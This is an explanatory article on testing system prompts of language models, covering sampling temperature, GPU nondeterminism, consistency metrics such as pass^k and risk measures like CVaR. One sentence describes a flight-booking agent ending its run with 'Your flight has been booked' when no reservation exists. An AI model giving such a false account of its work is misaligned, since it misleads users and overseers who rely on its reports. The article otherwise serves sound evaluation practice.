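# Output consistency and tail-risk evaluation of prompted language models

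## What it means to test a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on such models, and in most of these products the company writes standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Testing a prompt means finding out how the model behaves under those instructions, ideally before the product is released. The same instructions and the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so an evaluator has to measure a range of outputs and decide how much weight to give the bad ones relative to the rest.

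### Tokens, prompts and runs

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 English characters. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then picks one token, commonly by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, which a setting called temperature can flatten or sharpen. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response, which takes hundreds of draws for a long answer. If "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", the pair "all the" comes up in 0.44 × 0.77, or about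 34%, of attempts.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. It usually consists of a system prompt and a user's query. The deployer, who makes the system available to users, writes the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the deployer tells the model in the system prompt to "provide healthy recipes", a user asks "What should I cook?", and the model offers healthy dishes. Users normally don't see the system prompt, which the software silently places before their text, as Jurafsky and Martin describe.

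Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, define the system prompt as the standing layer of instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. It sets the assistant's identity, its tools, the format of its output and the rules for refusing a request or passing it on. It can run to thousands of tokens, and it changes over time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Anthropic revises it from time to time and keeps different versions for chats with and without web search. A test result applies only to the version tested. When a deployer is choosing among several versions, each is a candidate prompt.

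A run is one generation of an output. Repeated runs keep the prompt, the query and the settings fixed, so any difference between the outputs comes from the system itself. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and recommends several per test case because outputs vary. With an agent (a model that calls other programs and takes actions over many steps), one run covers the whole sequence of steps. The final message may then be the wrong thing to check, because a flight-booking agent can end its run with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

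### Queries and their rewordings

Any one query is a draw from the population of requests that the system will face once it is live, and each request can be phrased in many ways. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates a question from its wordings, and treats "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" as two forms of one question. A rewording changes the phrasing and keeps the meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the customer-service example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

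Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is harder than it looks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. By that standard, adding "in one word" to a question makes it a new question. Whether two phrasings mean the same thing also depends on context. On the website of a firm that sells both subscriptions and savings plans, "end my plan" is not a safe substitute for "cancel my subscription". Real users also reorder their conditions, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, so an evaluator has to judge case by case whether the request is still the same.

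### Scoring rules and judges

A scoring rule turns an output into a number or a verdict. For some queries, a short script can apply the rule. If the task is to add 457 and 3, the script checks for "460". Such checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can reject good answers. For example, a script that accepts only the exact string "Mary Shelley" as the author of *Frankenstein* rejects an output that reads "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley".

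Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct string to compare the output with. Human raters can score such outputs against written criteria, but this is expensive. The common substitute is a judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Anthropic lists flexibility and scale among the advantages of judges, and non-determinism and the need for calibration against human graders among the drawbacks. Because a judge is non-deterministic, it can add its own variation to the scores. If a system scores well on one run and badly on the next, the two outputs may be equally good and the judge may have scored them inconsistently. Scoring the same output several times is a simple check for this.

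### Three layers of variation

Once the scoring is settled, test results can vary at three levels. Repeated runs of the same wording can produce different results, as can different wordings of the same request. Some requests in the population are also harder for the system than others.

Researchers divide the variation in roughly this way, though they draw the boundaries differently. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, follows Biderman and colleagues in dividing it into the sample of questions, the randomness between runs, and the choice of prompt and scoring method. For a deployer, "choice of prompt" covers both the users' wording, which the deployer can't control, and the system prompt, which the deployer chooses. The test is meant to reveal differences between system prompts, and each candidate prompt has its own version of the three layers.

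The table below shows invented results from testing one customer-service system prompt on three queries, with two wordings of each query and three runs of each wording.

| Query | Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | "How do I reset my password?" | right | right | right |
| Password | "How can I set a new password?" | right | right | right |
| Cancellation | "Cancel my subscription" | right | right | right |
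| Cancellation | "End my plan" | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Refund | "Can I get a refund after 20 days?" | right | wrong | right |
| Refund | "It's been 20 days. Can I still get a refund?" | wrong | right | wrong |

Twelve of the 18 outputs are right, but the 67% accuracy combines three different situations. The model answers password questions correctly. Its success on cancellation requests depends entirely on the phrasing, so an evaluator who tried only "Cancel my subscription" could repeat the run a thousand times without finding the fault. Its answer to the refund question is right in some runs and wrong in others. The likely fixes also differ. Explaining in the system prompt that customers call a subscription a "plan" might solve the cancellation problem, while the refund answers look more like guesses by a model that doesn't have the refund policy in its prompt.

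Different systems would also score 67%. An assistant that handles passwords and cancellations perfectly but fails every refund question gets 12 out of 18. So does one that gets two out of three runs right on every wording of every query.

Many tests use one wording and one run per query. On the system in the table, such a test could give very different results. On run 1, the first wordings yield three right answers out of three, and the second wordings yield one. If the deployer had tested one candidate prompt with the first wordings and an equally good candidate with the second, the gap of 67 percentage points would have looked decisive. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that an evaluator who takes a single sample can make a similar mistake by reading sampling noise as an effect of the prompt.

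The 67% also weights the three queries equally, though nobody chose that weighting. If 80% of real customers asked about passwords and 10% about each of the other two topics, the same outputs would imply an accuracy of 0.8 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 90%.

### Accuracy and consistency are separate

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Output consistency is how far outputs, or their correctness, agree across runs or rewordings. In general, neither determines the other. If a shop accepts returns for 14 days and its assistant always says 30, the assistant is perfectly consistent on that question but has zero accuracy. An assistant that gave the right limit in two runs out of three would be more accurate but less consistent. Accuracy on a query guarantees agreement in correctness only at 100% or zero, when the outputs are all right or all wrong.

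Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The assistant with the 30-day error gives the wrong answer to every customer who asks, but a single test run exposes the error, and the deployer can correct the system prompt or route refund questions to staff. The erratic assistant passes a single test run two times in three. Its users may also be worse off if they cannot check its answers. A programmer who can run a model's code needs only one working attempt and can discard the others, but a customer who asks about a refund gets one answer and usually cannot tell whether it is correct.

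A consistency test also has to specify what should agree. Two outputs can both be correct without sharing a sentence, or both be wrong in different ways. For factual questions, the outputs normally need to agree in correctness. In creative work, the user may want variety between runs, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that some forms of consistency are less desirable there.

### Loss and risk measures

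Grading outputs only as right or wrong ignores how serious each failure is. An answer with a clumsy sentence and an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine may both count as failures, but the second is much worse. Evaluators therefore often use a loss, a score that is higher for worse outputs. It might be a toxicity score between 0 and 1, or a judge's rating with the scale reversed.

A loss describes one output. To compare two system prompts, the evaluator needs a risk measure, which summarises the losses over all queries and runs in one number. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) explicitly distinguishes losses from risk measures. The most familiar risk measure is the mean. Others, such as value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), describe only the high-loss end of the distribution, and some describe how unequally the losses fall on different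 groups of users.

The choice of risk measure can determine which of two prompts looks better. Suppose we take 100 outputs from each prompt. Every output from prompt A has a loss of 0.05, while prompt B produces 99 outputs with a loss of 0.01 and one with a loss of 0.90. B has the lower mean loss (about 0.019, against 0.05 for A), but A has the lower maximum loss (0.05, against 0.90 for B), even though the individual scores are the same in both comparisons. Whether B's one terrible answer outweighs its 99 slightly better ones depends on what the system is for, which more testing can't determine.

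### The deployer's question

The practical problem is choosing which of several system prompts to deploy. Zollo and colleagues describe an organisation that wants a helpful chatbot and worries about toxic replies. It can combine any of five instructions with any of five example exchanges, which gives 25 candidate prompts. It requires at least 92.5% of outputs to have a toxicity score below 0.05, and it wants to be 95% sure of this because an unlucky sample of test queries can make a poor prompt look acceptable. Among the prompts that pass, it can then choose the one with the best average helpfulness. The more usual practice is to skip this screening and pick the prompt with the best average on a test set, but Zollo and colleagues object that an average carries no information about outliers.

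Any such choice rests on a sample, which can mislead if it contains the wrong queries or becomes outdated. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that developers often fill their tests with cases selected for being difficult or adversarial. These cases are useful for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users. The queries users send also change with the seasons, world events and each new tool the system can use, so even a representative sample of last month's queries becomes outdated.

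The sample may also be too small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Williams and colleagues observe that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear even in a simulation of 1 million. If conversations fail independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

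Few deployers can test on anything like that scale. Suppose the organisation with 25 candidates collects 200 queries, writes two wordings of each and runs each wording three times. It must generate and score 30,000 outputs, but only 1,200 for each candidate. A failure that occurs in one output in 10,000 would most likely be absent from those 1,200. If the prompt were deployed, the failure would then affect about 100 users in every million conversations.

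## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Repeated runs of a prompt can give different outputs for two reasons. Most systems choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, and those probabilities shift slightly depending on what else the server is processing. A deployer can often turn off the random choice by setting the temperature to zero. Removing the small shifts requires special software that slows the servers down.

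### From scores to tokens

At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, writes it as:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

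Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks about something they bought 20 days ago. The assistant has written "We accept returns for", and suppose only three tokens can follow: "30" with a score of 2, "14" with a score of 1 and "90" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "30" rises to 0.87.

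| Next token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "14" | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.27 |
| "90" | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

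The last column shows truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common forms. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, "30" and "14" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "90" and rescales the other two.

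Truncation matters most in long answers. If a disastrous token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of 500 steps, the chance of drawing it at least once is about 39%, and truncation can reduce that to zero. But truncation filters tokens only by their probability, so in the example it removes the promise of 90 days and keeps the promise of 14 days, which is equally false. It will also let through a harmful answer that starts with ordinary words. An evaluator who tests with truncation on and deploys with it off may never see the failures that users get.

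Each draw also affects the rest of the answer, because the next scores depend on the text so far. After the same first four words, drawing "30" probably leads to instructions for sending the item back, while drawing "14" probably leads to telling the customer that they are too late.

Lowering the temperature helps this shop because the model gives the true limit the highest score. If the true limit were 14 days, the same scores would lead it to answer correctly in 24% of runs at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and none at 0.

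Temperature has no fixed effect on accuracy, and it had little effect in Grover's experiment, which gave 240 arithmetic problems to three small open models from 2023 and 2024. Mixtral-8x7B got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at a temperature of 1, and Qwen2.5-3B got 11.7% and 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, the only one not trained to follow instructions, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover measured consistency by how much the total accuracy varied between runs, which would miss a model that solved the same number of problems each time but not the same problems. Grover also ran greedy decoding only once per problem, assuming it would always give the same output.

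### What a seed fixes

Computers generate the random numbers for these draws with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence, but it doesn't fix the probabilities. In the returns example, the software might pick "30" whenever the random number is below the probability of "30", which is 0.6652. A random number of 0.6650 then gives "30". If the probability falls to 0.6648 on the next run, the same random number gives "14".

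Providers therefore promise only limited reproducibility. OpenAI says in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a "system fingerprint" all match. The fingerprint identifies the current combination of model weights and server configuration, which OpenAI may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns in *Reproducible output* that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere also offers a seed but cautions that model updates may invalidate it.

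Many providers offer no seed. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) left seeds unset in their tests for *ReasonBENCH* because, they say, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and most other providers in their study don't expose one. That claim is too strong for OpenAI, which has documented a seed but may be phasing it out. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and another has none.

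Some recent models ignore the temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who requests temperature zero from such a model could wrongly believe that the test used greedy decoding.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical requests should produce identical outputs, but in practice they can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with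 "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because the machine rounds away each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A model's scores come from long chains of such sums, so a different order can change the scores' last digits.

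Small numerical differences between runs usually don't change the output, because the leading token is well ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order between runs to the scheduling of the many threads that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result every time, down to the last bit.

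They instead trace the problem to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, split up sums differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. With one request, the kernel gives half the sum to each of two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). Four requests keep both processors busy without splitting sums, so each processor computes whole sums in order, as a + b + c + d. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would return the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but users can't control what others send.

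One changed token can change the rest of an answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B and then repeated them on a server with changing batches. In most cases, the two versions of an answer matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. After that, they typically differed again almost immediately.

### How much the outputs drift

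In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two models and divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs. In a separate condition, Nicholson reworded the prompts while keeping their meaning.

| Model | Temperature | Distinct outputs ÷ runs, same wording | Distinct outputs ÷ runs, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
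| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature zero, the fraction of distinct texts for gpt-4o-mini was 0.24. This fraction doesn't reflect how often each text appears, so it can't show that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson interprets it. Seven distinct texts in 30 runs give 0.23 whether one text appears 24 times and the others once each, or all seven are about equally common. The fraction also can't reach zero, since 30 identical outputs still give 1/30, or 0.03.

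It is unclear why Llama's fraction was above the minimum. Nicholson ran that model on a single GPU with one request at a time and fixed seeds, so changing batches can't be the cause.

Two different outputs can both be correct. Queens is part of New York City, for example, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right. Yuan and colleagues compared outputs and accuracy across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using greedy decoding. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs on the maths test MATH500 diverged between setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across the setups was about 1 percentage point.

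On AIME'24, a harder test with 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or roughly three problems, and the length of the model's answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Switching to FP32, a 32-bit format with smaller rounding errors, cut the share of diverging MATH500 outputs to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

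Potatmitis and colleagues found that benchmark scores varied between runs about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more. This is consistent with Nicholson's results, because texts can become more varied without the scores doing so. Rounding may not be the only cause. The tests used multi-step strategies that call a model repeatedly, and Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that randomness within the strategies may contribute.

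### The price of determinism

Engineers can remove the effect of server load with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions.

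The slowdown can be much larger. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens per second in total. When one request required a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

Newer designs try to avoid these kernels. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens the fast way, rechecks them in groups of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests need no correction, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check.

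Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own and fill every batch up to a fixed size with dummy tokens, so the order of addition stays the same. This method produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. The method works best on busy servers. With a single active request and more than 64 slots to fill, it was slower than the kernels it replaces.

The *Reproducibility* page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, limits the guarantees to the same hardware and software version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) likewise notes that batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different types of GPU.

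Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. They varied the batches, how the server split long prompts and its reuse of earlier computations, then checked whether the model's scores matched bit for bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, but these modes don't guarantee identical scores for every model. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a formal proof of determinism, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons and generated tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

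### What a fixed output leaves untested

Determinism helps deployers find faults, because if they change only one line of a system prompt, any difference in the output must come from that line. Greedy decoding on deterministic servers also leaves exactly one answer to check for each query, though this may not solve the problem of inconsistent outputs.

The answer from greedy decoding may not represent what the model usually produces. Suppose a reply to a refund request can start with "Yes" (probability 0.40), "No" (0.35) or "Unfortunately" (0.25). Greedy decoding picks "Yes" however many times the test is repeated, although 60% of the probability is on tokens that lead to a refusal.

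Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests underestimate rare, dangerous outputs. This objection is strong when the deployed product samples at random. In a greedy test, the shop's assistant would give the correct 30-day limit every time, but at a temperature of 1 it would give a third of customers the wrong number. The objection is weaker if the product uses greedy decoding on deterministic servers, because users would get exactly the outputs that the evaluator tested.

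Even then, users would have to send exactly the queries that the evaluator tested. Nicholson's rewordings more than doubled the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero for both models. Some increase is natural when the prompts differ, and a different output may be just as good. But greedy decoding does not make a model handle "End my plan" as well as "Cancel my subscription".

Evaluators can make outputs reproducible without giving up random sampling. The example in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, and its output is repeatable at any batch size. An evaluator could run each query with seeds 1 to 100 and later reproduce any failure exactly on the same hardware and software. If a query fails in 2% of runs, a hundred different seeds have about an 87% chance of catching a failure at least once, while a single seed has a 2% chance, however often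 the evaluator reruns it.

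## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

After running each query several times, an evaluator quantifies how much the runs agree. Some measures compare the output texts, and others compare only whether each output succeeded. A system can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so the right measure depends on what users need to stay the same.

### Comparing texts

The simplest measure, which Nicholson used, is the share of distinct outputs. It counts even trivial changes in wording as differences. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each at temperature zero. The five responses were identical for only 17.6% of requests, but a judge gave all five the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) for about 91%.

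Word overlap gives partial credit, for example by dividing the number of distinct words two outputs share by the number that appear in either. "You can return it after 20 days" and "You cannot return it after 20 days" share six of eight words and score 0.75, although they contradict each other. "Yes, refunds are available for 30 days" agrees with the first answer but shares only the word "days" with it, so the pair scores 1/13, or about 0.08.

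To compare meanings, evaluators often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1*, asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They then averaged the similarity over all 435 pairs of a model's answers to each question. After they rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash.

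These scores are less impressive than they look, because even two unrelated texts get 0.5 on the rescaled range. Thirty answers about bird flu in breast milk also have a lot in common whether or not they agree that the virus can infect a baby. A score of 0.93 is hard to interpret without knowing what two contradictory answers to the same question would get.

Averaging can also hide variation. Dalla Pria and colleagues tested GPT-5 with five different reasoning instructions and averaged the 30 vectors for each instruction before comparing them. They acknowledge that this smooths out the differences between runs. GPT-5's higher score across instructions (0.962) than across plain repeats (0.932) therefore doesn't show that changing the prompt made it more consistent.

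Semantic entropy works with groups of answers instead of degrees of similarity. Researchers developed it to flag answers that a model may have made up. A language model compares the outputs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share p_g of the runs falls in group g, the entropy is:

H = −Σ_g p_g log₂ p_g

Suppose a shop's AI assistant is asked about the return limit ten times and answers 30 days seven times, 14 days twice and 90 days once. The entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings. Rewording an answer doesn't change the entropy, as long as the answers are grouped correctly by meaning. Long answers are harder to group because two of them may agree on nine claims and differ on the tenth.

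None of these measures reflects correctness, so an assistant that always gives the wrong limit has an entropy of zero.

### Comparing outcomes

If the evaluator can score each output as right or wrong, the simplest comparison is the agreement rate, the share of tasks on which all runs reach the same verdict. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, splits this rate into tasks where every run is right and tasks where every run gives the same wrong verdict. An agreement rate of 90% could mean that all runs are right on 85% of tasks and wrong on 5%, or right on 60% and wrong on 30%.

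Two other measures count only successes. For a task that succeeds with probability p on each independent run:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The first is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators average each over the tasks in the test. Pass@k comes from code generation, where software can test several attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where k customers with the same problem all need it solved. In their tests, agents served simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. (Access@k and Reliable@k are counterparts for rewordings.)

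Outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues use, treats consistent failure as well as consistent success as agreement. It is the mean over tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula is closely related to how often two runs agree. If p is the task's probability of success, two runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)².

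The table compares three imaginary systems that all succeed in 80% of runs.

| Measure | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on half the tasks, 60% of the time on the rest | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Agreement between two runs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1 |
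| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1 |

The system in the first column has the highest pass@5 of the three but the lowest pass^5. A programmer who can test all five attempts should prefer it. A shop should usually prefer the system in the last column if its staff can take over the 20% of tasks that system cannot solve.

Pass@k can be misleading even as a measure of what a system can do. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that on a benchmark that never changes, an agent could store one successful sequence of actions and replay it blindly, and its expected success rate would equal pass@k. Pass^k barely distinguishes unreliable tasks from impossible ones. A task that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass^5 of only 0.002, although a better system prompt might fix it much more easily than an impossible task. None of these measures reflects how bad the failures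 are.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only when every task has the same success rate. When the rates differ, this estimate understates pass^k, because tasks with above-average rates raise pass^k by more than tasks with below-average rates lower it. In the table, the estimate is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for all three systems, but it is right only for the first. For two runs, the error is exactly the variance of the success rates across tasks. In the last column, the variance is 0.16, so pass^2 is 0.8² + 0.16, or 0.80.

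The error can be enormous in real tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user supplied details when asked, and a program then checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs. Raising that to the power of 20 gives about 0.002%, but its pass^20 was 46.9%. The model evidently succeeds nearly every time on almost half the tasks and does badly on most of the rest.

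The open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same mean, 57.4%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Mean success alone would not distinguish the two models, since the one-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks, so a deployer would find it harder to predict which customers need help from staff.

The differences can be large with far fewer runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

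### Estimates from a few runs

The formulas above use each task's true success rate, which evaluators have to estimate. If c of n runs succeed, Yao and colleagues give these unbiased estimates for one task:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If eight of ten runs succeed and k is 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes. The estimate of pass^5 is therefore 56/252, or about 0.22.

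The obvious alternative is to plug the observed success rate into p^k, which gives 0.8⁵, or 0.33. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that this plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k of the observed runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that plug-in estimates overstate pass^k and understate pass@k on average.

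A two-run example shows that the plug-in estimate is biased upward. If a task succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25. The probability that both runs succeed is 0.25, that one succeeds and the other fails is 0.5, and that both fail is 0.25. The plug-in estimates for these outcomes are 1, 0.25 and 0, and their average weighted by probability is 0.375. The unbiased estimates are 1, 0 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.25.

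Li and colleagues used the plug-in formula, so their pass^20 figures are too high. A task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.36 to their total, but would add 0 under the unbiased formula. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

The unbiased formulas also require at least k runs per task, so five runs can't give an unbiased estimate of pass^20. A perfect record over five runs is weak evidence of reliability, because a task that fails one time in ten still succeeds in all five runs with probability 0.59.

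Outcome consistency has a similar bias. A system that succeeds or fails by coin flip has a true score of zero, but five flips can't split evenly:

| Split of five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.625 | 0.04 |
| 4–1 | 0.3125 | 0.36 |
| 5–0 | 0.0625 | 1 |

Five coin flips have an average score of 0.2, although their true outcome consistency is 0. In general, if the true outcome consistency is C, the expected score from K independent runs is C + (1 − C)/K. The bias shrinks with more runs, to 0.1 for ten coin flips, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1.

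### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the widest test of consistency so far and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They used 26 airline tasks from the second, τ-bench, after leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

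Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tests with five rewordings of each task, with simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors, and with changes to data formats and the names of fields. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. The overall reliability score averages three parts:

- **Consistency** covers outcomes, the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses.
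- **Robustness** is the accuracy under rewordings, faults or format changes divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- **Predictability** reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety violations separately, because an average could hide rare but severe ones.

Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

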